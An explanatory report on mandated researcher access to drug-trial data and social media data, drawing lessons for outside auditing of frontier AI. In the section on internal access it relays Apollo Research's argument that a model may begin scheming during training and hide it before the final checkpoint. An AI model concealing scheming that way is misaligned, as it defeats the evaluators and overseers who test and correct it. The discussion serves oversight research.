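# Mandated Researcher Access in Medicine and Social Media, and What It Suggests for Frontier AI

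## What outside access means and who can grant it

Outside access is the ability of people who do not work for a company to examine its product or its records. Its history is longest in medicine, where companies test their own drugs and so hold most of the evidence on whether those drugs work. Governments have gradually required them to share some of it. In 2022 the European Union extended this approach to social media with the Digital Services Act, which gives researchers a right to certain platform data. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the companies that build them, is the newest case, and access there still depends mostly on what the companies agree to. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.

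An outside researcher is a person who studies a company's product or records and whom the company neither employs nor directs.

### Why a company's own account may be incomplete

Suppose a company runs ten equally sized trials of a new drug. In three, patients on the drug improve by 6 points more than patients on a placebo, and in the other seven the drug makes no difference. The company publishes only the first three. A doctor who reads every published trial will conclude that the drug improves scores by 6 points, when the average over all ten trials is 1.8. The company hasn't falsified any numbers, so the doctor can't find the problem by reading the three papers more carefully. The same distortion occurs if a company runs ten safety tests of an AI model and publishes only the three with favorable results.

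The antidepressant vilazodone, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved in 2011, comes close to this. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, found seven trials of it in the FDA's files. Journals had published both of the positive trials but none of the five negative ones. Turner and colleagues could count the missing trials only because a company that wants approval must report all its mid-stage and late-stage trials to the FDA, so a complete list existed outside the company.

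A drug can look more effective in journals than it did in its trials, because some unfavourable trials go unpublished and others are reported as positive. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* traced 105 antidepressant trials from the FDA's files to the journals. The FDA considered 53 of them positive and 52 negative or questionable. Journals published 52 of the positive trials and 25 of the others. Ten of those 25 appeared positive in print, because the articles omitted unfavourable outcomes or swapped the main outcome for a secondary one. As a result, 62 of the 77 published trials (about 81%) appeared positive, whereas the FDA had judged only 50% of all the trials positive.

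Reporting has improved somewhat. Turner and colleagues found that journals reported 47% of the negative trials of newer antidepressants in line with the FDA's verdict, up from 11% for older ones. But *Reporting bias in medical research* documented the problem well beyond antidepressants, in treatments for 40 conditions.

Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* quotes Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, complaining at a Stanford workshop that AI companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". Drug companies did the same, but outsiders to an AI company usually have nothing like the FDA's list. Brundage and colleagues note that outsiders can rarely tell from public information whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), a digest of research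 and policy news, cites a count of 27 private model variants that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4. Testing many variants is ordinary engineering, but if a company publicises only the best score, outsiders who don't know about the other variants will overrate the model.

Even a company that hides no bad results can publish a conclusion that its evidence does not support. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, issued a risk report with a section on AI that automates AI research. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI agents, reviewed that section and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion. One reason was that an internal survey on model use provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of its sample size and question design. METR also noted that the section relied substantially on non-public evidence, which Anthropic had only summarised.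 Ordinary readers therefore could not check the conclusion.

Companies can give outsiders access without publishing everything. Trial records contain patients' medical histories, and some details of an AI model's safeguards would help people defeat them. Brundage and colleagues accept that much of the relevant material is legitimately confidential and needs an expert to interpret it. They propose letting qualified outsiders examine the material and publish their conclusions, but not the material itself.

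### Four things a company can open

| | Drug | Social media platform | AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published results | Journal articles; summary results in a public register | Transparency reports; the company's research papers | System cards (the documents that accompany a new model); benchmark scores |
| The product itself | The drug, for use in a new trial | Public posts and advertisements; the feed as a user sees it | The released model, through an app or a programming interface; its weights, if the company releases them |
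| Raw records | Clinical study reports; individual participant data | Logs of what users saw, shared and reported; removed posts | Evaluation logs; training data; usage records |
| Internal systems and staff | Factories; minutes of safety meetings; trial staff | Ranking code; internal experiments; engineers | Training code; checkpoints; unreleased weights; staff interviews |

A clinical study report is the full report of a drug trial, often thousands of pages long, that a company submits to a regulator. Individual participant data are the records of each patient in a trial, rather than totals and averages. Weights are the learned numbers that make up an AI model, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at one point in its training. Training code is the software used to train the model. An evaluation log records a tester's prompts, the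 model's outputs and their scores.

Researchers can get published results almost for free, but the company has already chosen which ones to release. Using the product itself lets researchers produce new evidence without trusting the company's. This is more useful in AI than in medicine, because a new drug trial is expensive and takes years, while anyone with an account can test a chatbot right away. However, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that the safeguards on a public product can hide what the underlying model can do. They sort access to a model by depth, from "black-box" (ask questions, read answers) to "white-box" (inspect and retrain the model). Brundage and colleagues also report complaints from testers that companies, without telling anyone, update a model halfway through a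 test or substitute a weaker version when their servers are overloaded.

Raw records let an outsider redo the company's analysis using the company's own evidence. A reader who had access to all seven vilazodone trials would not have been misled. Raw records also pose the greatest privacy risk, because they describe identifiable patients and users.

Access to internal systems and staff lets outsiders learn how the company made the product and what it did when something looked wrong. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, has argued for access to checkpoints in particular. According to MINT Lab's summary, Apollo argues that a model may start to scheme partway through training and then learn to conceal it, or lose the visible signs, before the company saves the final version, so tests of that version would miss it. Interviews with staff can explain what documents leave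 out, such as why a manager overrode a warning, but they have been rare in AI. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues knew of only one staff interview in the deeper assessments they surveyed. Embedded evaluators, who are outside researchers working inside a company's premises or systems under an agreement with it, have since gone further.

### Researchers, regulators, auditors and contractors

Asking who chose the research question, who paid, and who controls publication is more useful than calling anyone from outside a company "independent", as news reports tend to do.

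A contracted tester works for the company, which sets the question and pays for the work. The contract determines what the tester may publish. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) want the public to know whether a company pays an outside evaluator and whether it restricts what the evaluator may disclose. OpenAI has begun to share the confidentiality and publication terms it uses with outside testers.

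A paid auditor checks the company's claims against a standard, which in mature fields somebody else has written. The auditor publishes an opinion, but the underlying papers stay private. The weak point is that the company normally pays the auditor. Miles Brundage and colleagues recall that Enron, the US energy company that collapsed in 2001, paid its auditor Arthur Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen therefore had a large client to keep happy, and it ended up auditing work it had helped design. To avoid this problem in AI, Brundage, who led the writing of *Frontier AI Auditing*, has suggested a rule under which companies "can pay but not select" their auditor, according to MINT Lab. A proposal on Tech Policy Press would have AI companies pay into a common fund for assessments.

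Regulators are public authorities with legal powers. They choose their own questions within those powers, taxpayers or industry fees fund them, and the law governs what they may release. They often see far more than they publish, so their access does not automatically extend to anyone else. In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, published a coalition letter that urged President Trump to release his administration's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier AI systems. The framework gives the federal government priority access under a confidential process but gives outside researchers none. Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, has argued in a comment on the European Commission's powers that some serious risks cannot be detected without examining a model's weights and infrastructure. Giving officials that access would not change what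 academics can see.

Outside researchers choose their own questions, are paid by universities, charities or grants, and publish without needing the company's permission. Bommasani and colleagues see three strengths in outside research: thousands of people are willing to do the work, they come from more varied backgrounds than company staff, and they have no commercial tie to the developer. But people with no tie to a company usually get the least access to it.

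Organisations do not always fit one role. METR accepts no money from AI companies, though it uses their models for free. In August 2026 it published an investigation of a hacking incident that involved OpenAI's AI agents. It had agreed the scope with OpenAI beforehand, according to MINT Lab, and the scope excluded how the agents' behaviour arose during training. METR was therefore funded like an outside researcher, but its limited choice of question made it somewhat closer to a contractor. AVERI, the auditing nonprofit that Brundage heads, combined the roles differently when it tested one of Google's Gemini models the same month. It took no payment and used questions that Google could not see, but it gave the results to Google in confidence and no safety score was made public.

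### Mandates and voluntary offers

A mandate is a legal duty to give access. A voluntary offer is access that a company chooses to give, on terms it sets and can later change.

Voluntary and mandated access usually differ in who acts as gatekeeper, meaning who decides which researchers get access and to what. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* invited researchers to apply to the company for early use of its next models, so OpenAI was the gatekeeper for research on its own models. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the AI companies' industry body, says its member firms use outside assessments "where appropriate", and the firms judge what is appropriate. Under the Digital Services Act, a public authority vets the researchers who want a platform's internal data, and the platform has a duty to respond.

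A company that volunteers access can grant it within weeks and can include material that no legislature has thought to request. Anthropic, for example, gave METR (2026) an unredacted copy of a report on the risk that its Claude Opus 4.6 model would commit sabotage, while the company had removed passages from the public version. But a company can refuse the next request. Brundage and colleagues write that evaluators depend on company goodwill. An evaluator who hopes to be invited back has some reason to soften the first report.

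A mandate can also give researchers no access. From January 2028, an Illinois law will require the largest frontier developers to commission independent audits each year and publish summaries. Developers will have to admit the auditors, but the law gives university researchers no right to examine anything beyond the published summaries.

Another legal tool, the safe harbour, protects researchers from lawsuits or account bans if they act in good faith. It makes it less risky to study a product already on sale, but doesn't give access to anything new. Bommasani and colleagues report that AI companies' terms of service often prohibit safety research, and that over 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 asking for such protection.

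### Questions to ask of each case

Access regimes in medicine, social media and AI differ in almost every detail, but the same five questions apply to all of them.

- Who decides which researchers get in? It may be the company, a regulator, a court or a panel that none of them controls.
- What does the company open? For vilazodone, the journals held two trials and the FDA's files held seven.
- How fast does access arrive, and how long does it last? Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, Charnock and colleagues note. A data request that takes two years may still be useful for a drug that doctors will prescribe for decades, and is close to useless for an AI model that its maker replaces within months.
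- Who may publish? A right to look is worth much less if the company can edit the findings or sit on them.
- What happens if the company refuses? The answer may be a fine, a court order, some bad press or nothing at all.

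## The US law that makes drug trials report their results

The simplest way to give outsiders access to a company's information is to make the company publish it. Since 2007, US law has required the sponsors of many drug and device trials (the companies, universities or agencies responsible for them) to post a summary of the results on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov. Anyone can read these summaries without needing approval. The drawback is that readers get totals and averages, not full clinical study reports or individual participant data.

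### Registering trials in advance

In 1997, Congress ordered a public list of trials of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, opened the list as ClinicalTrials.gov in 2000. Sponsors could still withhold unfavourable results, and some did. *Beyond Trial Registration* (Sim and Detmer, 2005) reports that GlaxoSmithKline settled a $2.5 million lawsuit in 2004 over its suppression of trial results showing that its antidepressant paroxetine increased suicidal thoughts in children.

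Medical journals acted before Congress did. From July 2005, the members of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors refused to publish a new trial unless its sponsor had registered it before enrolling the first patient. No law backed the rule, but companies had a reason to follow it because they wanted doctors to read about their drugs in journals.

Registration shows outsiders that a trial exists and what its researchers planned to measure. The plan matters because researchers who choose their main outcome after seeing the results are more likely to "find" a benefit that isn't real. Suppose a drug does nothing, and a trial measures 20 unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of showing a benefit by luck. The chance that at least one shows a benefit is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, compared with 5% for a single outcome named in advance.

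Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, found a pattern that fits this explanation. They examined the 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart and circulatory disease that the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, part of NIH, supported between 1970 and 2012. Each trial had direct costs of more than $500,000 a year. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later.

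A drop that large is very unlikely to be luck, but it doesn't prove that registration was the cause. ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, so none of the earlier trials could have registered there before publication. Comparing registered trials with unregistered ones is therefore close to comparing newer trials with older ones, and anything else that changed between the two periods could explain the drop. For example, heart care improved a great deal, which left less room for a new drug to help. Researchers may also have tested their most promising ideas first. And very large trials often find no benefit anyway. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* counted 120 of them across medicine, and only 33 significantly favoured the treatment on the main outcome.

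Registration may well explain part of the change. Checking the original protocols of the 17 positive trials for switched outcomes would be a better test than the before-and-after count. That test would still cover only publicly supported trials, and companies have stronger reasons to want a positive result.

### What the 2007 law requires

A registry entry can show that a trial took place without showing what it found. Congress addressed this in section 801 of the FDA Amendments Act of 2007. *Memorandum and Order* (Buchwald, 2020), a federal judge's ruling on the law, recounts that Congress suspected sponsors of misleading the public by releasing only favourable results.

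The law covers most controlled trials of drugs and devices that the FDA regulates, but leaves out the earliest stage (phase 1 drug trials and small feasibility studies of devices). A sponsor must register a trial within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. It must then submit results within one year of the primary completion date, which is the day researchers take the last measurement of the main outcome. If the FDA approves the product only after the trial ends, the sponsor has until 30 days after approval. The basic summary has four parts:

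- who the patients were, and how many dropped out or were left out of the analysis;
- the results for the main and secondary outcomes, with tests of statistical significance;
- a contact for scientific questions;
- whether the sponsor has an agreement that restricts the lead investigator from discussing or publishing the results.

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which oversees the FDA and NIH, had until September 2010 to write the detailed regulations. It published them six years late, and this "Final Rule" took effect on 18 January 2017. The rule clarified which trials the law covers. It also extended the duty to report results to trials of products that the FDA has not approved, if the trials finished on or after that date, though sponsors can apply for a delay. This closed a large gap, because drugs that fail their trials are usually never approved, and a law limited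 to approved drugs would not cover those trials.

Sponsors who don't comply can be fined up to $10,000 a day, adjusted for inflation, but the daily fines start only if the FDA sends a formal notice and the sponsor doesn't fix the problem within 30 days.

### How many sponsors complied

The first results required under the Final Rule were due in January 2018. For *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020), DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre downloaded the entire registry of about 316,000 trials in September 2019. They wrote software to identify the trials that the law covered and whose reporting deadline had passed, and found 4,209.

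| Results submitted by September 2019 | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within the one-year limit | 1,722 | 40.9% |
| Late | 964 | 22.9% |
| Not at all | 1,523 | 36.2% |

Companies reported on time more often than other sponsors. Fierce Biotech's *More than half clinical trials still hidden from public view* gives the on-time rates as 50% for industry, 34% for other non-government sponsors and 31% for the US government. Experience also seems to matter a lot. After adjusting for other differences, DeVito and colleagues found that the sponsors with the most registered trials had about 12 times the odds of reporting on time that the smallest sponsors had. But overdue company trials were more likely than overdue non-industry trials to stay unreported.

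It is hard to say how much the Final Rule improved reporting. A 2015 study found that only 13.4% of trials reported results within a year, but it included some trials that the law did not cover. DeVito and colleagues found that submissions rose steeply as each trial's deadline approached, so the deadline probably changed behaviour even without fines. By mid-2018, though, the share of trials reporting on time had stopped rising.

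The researchers also turned their software into a public website. The site, the FDAAA TrialsTracker's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, lists overdue trials by name, ranks sponsors and estimates the fines the government could have collected. Its makers at the University of Oxford were still updating it in November 2026. Goldacre (2015) had argued for this kind of public audit in *How to Get All Trials Reported*, before the Final Rule existed. The audit is easy to run because the registry is public and machine-readable, and because sponsors are legally bound by what their own entries state, even if those entries are out of date. However, ClinicalTrials.gov keeps confidential whether a trial belongs to a new drug application, so DeVito and colleagues left out trials where that information would have decided whether the law applied.

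### Why sponsors miss the deadline

Many trials probably report late for reasons other than concealment. Half of the trials in the 2019 count had 57 participants or fewer, and a small university trial may have no staff who know the reporting system. TranspariMED, a campaign group critical of sponsors, considers deliberate concealment less of a problem in universities (*FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities*, 2026). It argues that academics gain nothing in their careers by reporting a treatment that failed. A comment that the University of Oxford published with the 2020 study recommends a senior "transparency officer" to help investigators report, and suggests that universities count complete reporting when they evaluate staff.

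Academics who have already written a journal article may also see the registry summary as duplicate paperwork. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* examined 1,091 trials that finished between 2014 and 2017, some of which the US law didn't cover. Journal articles reported results for 69% of the trials, but only 46% had results in a registry. A registry summary can add to what an article reports. Earlier research that DeVito and colleagues cite found the summaries more complete than journal articles in many respects, and for some trials the registry is the only place where results appear.

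A trial can also appear to lack results while its sponsor's submission is being reviewed by the National Library of Medicine, the part of NIH that runs the registry. But this delay can't explain the 1,523 trials missing results in the 2019 count, because the researchers treated anything under review as reported.

### *Seife v. HHS* and the unused fines

HHS itself gave sponsors one more reason not to report. In its introduction to the Final Rule, HHS wrote that a sponsor's duty to report a trial's results depended on whether the product was approved on the day the trial finished. A trial that finished before January 2017 was therefore exempt if the drug was approved only after the trial ended. This exempted many of the trials that sponsors had run to win approval.

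Charles Seife, a journalist who investigates drug trials, and Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, sued. One of Seife's examples was the antibiotic omadacycline. Its maker, Paratek, claimed it had enrolled 790 patients in a trial that it formally ended in 2012, but the registry later listed 143. The FDA approved the drug in 2018, and the trial's results were still not public when the court ruled.

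In February 2020 Buchwald decided that the exemption was unlawful. The statute requires results for any drug that "is approved", and she read "is" as the present tense, so a drug's earlier trials count if it has approval now. Ropes & Gray's *Federal district court holds clinical trial sponsors must submit more data* (2020), a law firm's note to clients, warned that this could be a heavy burden for sponsors who had relied on the exemption. That seems partly fair, since the staff who ran a trial in 2009 may have left long ago. The judge's answer to this concern was that sponsors had known the wording of the law since 2007, and that HHS had created the problem by misreading it.

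The plaintiffs lost the other half of the case, which concerned enforcement. The law requires NIH to post a public notice beside each trial that breaks the rules. But the notice must state any penalty and whether the sponsor has corrected the record, and Buchwald reasoned that neither fact exists until the FDA has sent its own notice. The FDA may choose whether to send one, and it had never done so at the time of the ruling. Courts generally can't review an agency's choice not to enforce. So the daily fines and the public notices both depended on the FDA, and no outsider could force it to act. *The Lost Decade*, an article on the aftermath, calls the ruling at least symbolically important but predicts little practical effect without enforcement.

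In 2018 the FDA told DeVito and colleagues that it aimed for "voluntary compliance". DeVito and colleagues estimated that strict enforcement could have brought in over $4 billion in fines by September 2019. The FDA sent its first formal notice in April 2021, and by early 2026 its *ClinicalTrials.gov* notices page listed eight, none with a fine. The agency has sent far more preliminary warnings, and FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* counts 232 since 2013. When a campaign group petitioned for more, the FDA agreed to publish these warnings but refused to commit to fines, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*. Two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex Pharma, received noncompliance letters in October 2026, according to Russo (2026) in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*.

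Formal notices appear to work when the FDA sends them. Universities Allied for Essential Medicines (UAEM), the group behind the petition, describes the early notices as highly successful in getting results posted. But the FDA selected those few cases, so it would be rash to assume the same success rate across thousands of trials. Nobody knows what effect an actual fine would have. Still, the low compliance in 2019 is about what one would expect if sponsors who missed the deadline had learned that nothing would happen to them.

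On 30 March 2026 the FDA took a broader step, messaging more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials that seemed to lack results. The FDA (2026) reported that results were missing for 29.6% of the trials that the law very probably covers. TranspariMED cites an independent tracker's figure of 21.5%. The figures differ partly because it is hard to tell which trials the law covers. King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* notes that the agency did not disclose which years it had examined.

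Both figures are lower than the 36% that was missing in 2019, so reporting has probably improved. But sponsors of older trials have had more years to report late, which could explain some of the fall. Reporting is also still slow by at least one measure. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, looked at 6,763 studies linked to new drugs approved between 2016 and 2024 and found that results took longer, on average, than the one-year limit to appear.

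TranspariMED, the campaign group that suggested the mass messages, expects them to bring out hundreds of missing results, as similar nudges did in Europe. Christopher Morten, a law professor who led the petition for fines, worried that the effort might be "more symbolic than substantive". TranspariMED plans to obtain the list of recipients through a freedom of information request and check how many went on to report.

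## How European courts opened drug companies' trial reports

A results summary on ClinicalTrials.gov consists of a few tables. The clinical study report for the same trial also contains the protocol, the analysis plan and detailed listings of side effects. Before 2010, outside researchers could rarely read these reports because companies and the regulators who received the reports treated them as confidential.

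In Europe, people gained access to drug companies' trial reports through a general freedom of information law. EU Regulation 1049/2001 gives the public a right to documents that EU bodies hold, including those written by others. One such body, the European Medicines Agency (EMA), assesses new drugs for the whole EU, and companies must send it their trial reports to get a drug approved. But the law has an exception for documents whose release would undermine a company's commercial interests, and most disputes since 2007 have been over how far that exception reaches.

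### Two anti-obesity drugs

In June 2007 two researchers at the Nordic Cochrane Centre in Denmark, part of an international network that reviews medical evidence, asked the EMA for the study reports and protocols for two anti-obesity drugs, orlistat and rimonabant. They thought journal articles on drug trials were often biased and wanted to do their own analysis. The EMA refused twice, citing commercial interests. *Access to regulatory data from the European Medicines Agency* describes a similar case from March 2007, when a German institute that assesses treatments for the public health insurance system asked for reports on an inhaled insulin whose manufacturer wouldn't cooperate. The EMA replied that it needed the manufacturer's consent to release them.

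The Danish centre's researchers complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU bodies but can only make recommendations. Over the next two years, the EMA told him that competitors could use the reports to develop similar drugs or work out the company's long-term plans, and that the reports contained personal data. It said that removing the confidential parts would take too much staff time, because one drug's file filled about 500 volumes of 300 to 400 pages each, and that whatever remained would be worthless to the researchers. The agency also argued that evaluating medicines was a task it did not share with the public.

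The Ombudsman's staff inspected the files in October 2009, and what they found contradicted most of these arguments. The reports contained nothing about the drugs' composition, how to manufacture them or how the companies planned to market them. They identified patients only by numbers, which nobody outside could link to a person. The burden of redaction was a more valid concern. By then the researchers had narrowed their request to 15 late-stage, placebo-controlled trials. The seven orlistat trials came to 33 volumes, but a single rimonabant trial could run to 26,000 pages. Still, the Danish medicines regulator had already released 56 study reports on another anti-obesity drug, 14,309 pages in all, within about a year of the request and over the manufacturer's objection.

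In May 2010 the Ombudsman found that the refusal was maladministration. The EMA agreed in August to release the documents and apply the same principles to future requests. In November it adopted a new policy on access to documents, now called Policy 0043, under which anyone can ask for a trial report once the agency has decided on the drug.

Rimonabant had already left the European market by then. The EMA had recommended suspending it in 2008, and it told the Ombudsman that this showed its own reviews worked. That is a fair point, but a three-year process doesn't help a researcher who wants to warn people about a drug they are taking now.

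In 2008 the EMA told the Ombudsman that its rules didn't let it choose between applicants based on their motives. In January 2009 he suggested that it could still give these researchers private access and keep the reports from everybody else. The EMA still refused, and when it agreed to grant access in 2010, it did so under the general rules. Under those rules, no official decides whether a researcher is qualified or has a good enough question, and a rival drug company has the same right to ask as a university.

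### Four years of asking for the Tamiflu reports

Tamiflu (oseltamivir) is an influenza drug made by the Swiss company Roche. Governments stockpiled it in case of a pandemic, expecting it to prevent complications and keep people out of hospital. The United States had spent nearly $1.5 billion on it by 2009, and Pulse's *Gold standard review casts further doubt on benefit of antivirals for flu* puts the UK's spending at almost £424 million for about 40 million doses.

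*The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports* (Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar, 2012) traced most and perhaps all of these expectations to one 2003 article, which pooled ten of Roche's trials. The FDA knew of the same trials but had concluded that Tamiflu had not been shown to reduce complications, and it made Roche say so on the label.

Doshi and his co-authors belonged to a Cochrane team that was updating its review of the drug in 2009, and they asked Roche for the data behind the article. Roche offered a contract that would have required them to keep all the data and the contract's existence secret. The team declined because readers of the review couldn't have known where the data came from. In December 2009, after the team had criticised the evidence in the BMJ, Roche publicly promised "full study reports" for the ten trials within days. It then supplied about 3,200 pages, which contained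 only portions of the reports.

Over the following year and a half Roche gave one reason after another for sending no more. It cited patient confidentiality and intellectual property, questioned the reviewers' independence, and complained that they copied journalists into emails. It also said that reviewing detailed data was a job for regulators. In April 2011 it told the reviewers, "You have all the detail you need to undertake a review". Doshi and colleagues accept that one of Roche's requests was reasonable. It wanted to see the reviewers' analysis plan before releasing reports on further trials, a safeguard much like registering a trial in advance. The reviewers sent the plan in December 2010 and still didn't get the reports.

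The EMA was more forthcoming, and in 2011 it gave the team tens of thousands of pages under its new policy. But the agency didn't have the full reports for at least 15 Tamiflu trials, apparently because it had never asked Roche for them. Outsiders who seek a company's records through its regulator can get only what the regulator has collected.

For the rest, the reviewers needed Roche, which had no legal duty to help them, so they tried to embarrass it publicly. In an open letter quoted in Medical Xpress' *Release all Tamiflu data as promised, argue researchers* (2012), they pointed out that the EMA and the Ombudsman now saw no reason to withhold anonymised trial data after approval, and asked why Roche should not "at the minimum" meet this standard. In March 2013 Doshi complained that the company had still not provided "even a single full study report", according to Medical Xpress' *Cochrane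 group skeptical about latest Roche pledges* (2013). The next month, Roche agreed to hand over reports on all 74 trials it had sponsored, after editing them for patient confidentiality and "legitimate commercial interests", according to Cohen's *Roche offers researchers access to all Tamiflu trials* (2013).

GlaxoSmithKline also supplied its reports on Relenza (zanamivir), a similar drug. Heneghan, Jefferson and Doshi put the total at 107 reports and about 150,000 pages. The team posted all the reports online for anyone to download.

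### What the reports showed, and why experts still disagree

The new review came out in April 2014. According to *Oseltamivir for influenza in adults and children* (2014), the BMJ version, the team had reports on 83 Tamiflu trials and formally analysed 20 of them. In adults the drug shortened symptoms by 16.8 hours, which *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children* (Jefferson, Jones and colleagues, 2014), the Cochrane version, gives as a reduction from 7 days to 6.3. The team found no significant effect on hospital admissions. The drug did help prevent influenza symptoms when people took it before falling ill, with one case avoided for every 33 people treated.

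Fewer patients on Tamiflu reported pneumonia (about one fewer in every 100), but no trial had confirmed the diagnosis with an X-ray or a laboratory test. In the five trials that used a more detailed form to record pneumonia, the benefit wasn't statistically significant. Someone reading only the journal articles would probably never learn details like these.

Roche disagreed with the conclusions. Its subsidiary Genentech (2014) objected that the reviewers had used only 20 of the 77 available trials and had ignored observational studies and the patient-level data that Roche had offered. The first complaint is weak. The review covered only placebo-controlled trials in people exposed to natural influenza, and Roche itself had argued in 2011 that many of its other studies, which tested how healthy volunteers absorb the drug, were unlikely to be useful in such an analysis. The complaint about patient-level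 data is stronger, because these data let an analyst separate patients who had influenza from those who only seemed to.

Dobson, Whitley and colleagues did this in *Oseltamivir treatment for influenza in adults* (*The Lancet*, 2015), using nine trials with 4,328 patients. Roche paid for the work through a foundation. Neither Roche nor the foundation had a role in the analysis, according to the researchers' statement, which Oxford's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine reproduced (CEBM, 2015).

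| Effect of Tamiflu in adults | Jefferson and colleagues, all treated patients | Dobson and colleagues, confirmed influenza unless stated |
|---|---|---|
| Time to relief of symptoms | 16.8 hours shorter | 25.2 hours shorter (17.8 hours among all treated patients) |
| Hospital admissions | No significant difference | 0.6%, against 1.7% on placebo |
| Chest complications | Unverified pneumonia down by 1 percentage point | Complications needing antibiotics: 4.9%, against 8.7% on placebo |
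| Nausea | Up by 3.7 percentage points | Up by 3.7 percentage points (all patients assessed for safety) |
| Vomiting | Up by 4.6 percentage points | Up by 4.7 percentage points (all patients assessed for safety) |
| Psychiatric effects | More in prevention trials; more at higher doses in two treatment trials | No effect found in treatment trials |

The two teams' estimates of the effect on symptoms differ mostly because the teams count different patients. When they count the same patients, their estimates are close, at 16.8 and 17.8 hours. Suppose a drug shortens symptoms by 24 hours for people who have influenza and does nothing for people with some other virus. If two-thirds of the patients in a trial have influenza, the average reduction is 16 hours. A doctor who prescribes on symptoms alone should expect something like the smaller benefit, while a doctor with a positive test result could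 hope for the larger one.

The larger number may not be reliable, though. Jefferson and colleagues found that patients on Tamiflu were less likely to show a fourfold rise in influenza antibodies. If a trial uses antibodies to decide who was infected, the drug may affect who gets counted, and the "infected" patients in the two groups would then not be quite comparable.

Hospital admissions are harder to reconcile. On the two-thirds assumption, the fall of 1.1 percentage points among infected patients would shrink to about 0.7 points among all patients. The Cochrane team's margin of error was nearly one point in either direction, so their data can't rule this out. Hospital admission was rare in these trials, so both analyses depend on few cases.

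Public health bodies mostly did not change their advice. According to a timeline by CEBM, whose director was one of the reviewers, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention continued to recommend the drug, and NICE, which sets treatment guidance in England, thought the review was unlikely to change its recommendations. Some influenza specialists argued that the trials had enrolled mostly healthy people with mild illness and were not designed to detect an effect on severe disease, so doctors should rely on observational studies of hospital patients. The reviewers replied that such studies are more prone to bias than randomised trials.

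Releasing the reports changed the argument about Tamiflu but did not end it. In 2010 the two sides disputed whether outsiders had enough information to judge the drug. By 2015 they disputed which patients to count and how much weight to give observational data, and other researchers could check many of the steps in their analyses.

### The companies sue

After the EMA began releasing trial reports, the drug companies AbbVie and InterMune sued it in 2013. AbbVie wanted to stop the release of three study reports on Humira, its widely sold anti-inflammatory drug. Judges blocked the releases while the cases were pending, but the EU's highest court set those orders aside. Both companies then settled, so no court decided whether trial reports are confidential (Röttger-Wirtz, 2018, *The EMA Access to Documents Policy put to Trial*). The EMA withheld parts of the Humira reports, which led to an inquiry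 by the European Ombudsman (*Decision on own-initiative inquiry OI/3/2014/FOR*).

Companies again challenged the release of their documents in 2015. PTC Therapeutics objected to the release of a study report on its drug Translarna, and MSD Animal Health objected to the release of toxicology reports on Bravecto, a veterinary medicine. Pari Pharma brought a similar case. In all three cases a competitor had requested the documents, which suggests that the industry's worry about rivals had some basis.

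PTC and MSD argued that courts should presume such reports confidential in their entirety. The General Court, the lower of the two EU courts, rejected this argument in February 2018, and the Court of Justice dismissed the companies' appeals in January 2020, against the opinion of its adviser, Advocate General Hogan. Hogan's opinion had surprised many observers, according to *CJEU rejects presumption of confidentiality of documents* (Bore, 2020).

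These cases set a demanding test for commercial confidentiality. Because the public should have the widest possible access, courts read the exceptions narrowly. A company that wants to keep something secret has to identify the particular passages, explain the "nature, purpose and scope" of the data in them, and show how their release would "specifically and actually" undermine its commercial interests. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court confirms the right of access to documents* (2020), the harm has to be reasonably foreseeable, and a general claim that rivals might misuse the data isn't enough. The company also has to make its case to the EMA before the agency decides. PTC had not done so, and the evidence it later produced in court didn't count.

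The EMA has to give the same kind of explanation if it wants to refuse a request. Even when release would cause real commercial harm, an overriding public interest can justify it. The judges never had to weigh harm against public interest here because the companies hadn't shown any harm.

Röttger-Wirtz describes the arguments that failed in the General Court. The companies pointed to the large sums they had spent on the studies, but every drug company spends heavily on studies. They claimed that their study designs contained valuable know-how, but the studies followed published guidelines. PTC argued that its report was worth more than the sum of its parts, which the judges found too vague. A company could still win by pointing to something unusual, such as an original method or a genuine business strategy. Before agreeing to release PTC's report, the EMA itself removed the method for measuring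 the drug's concentration.

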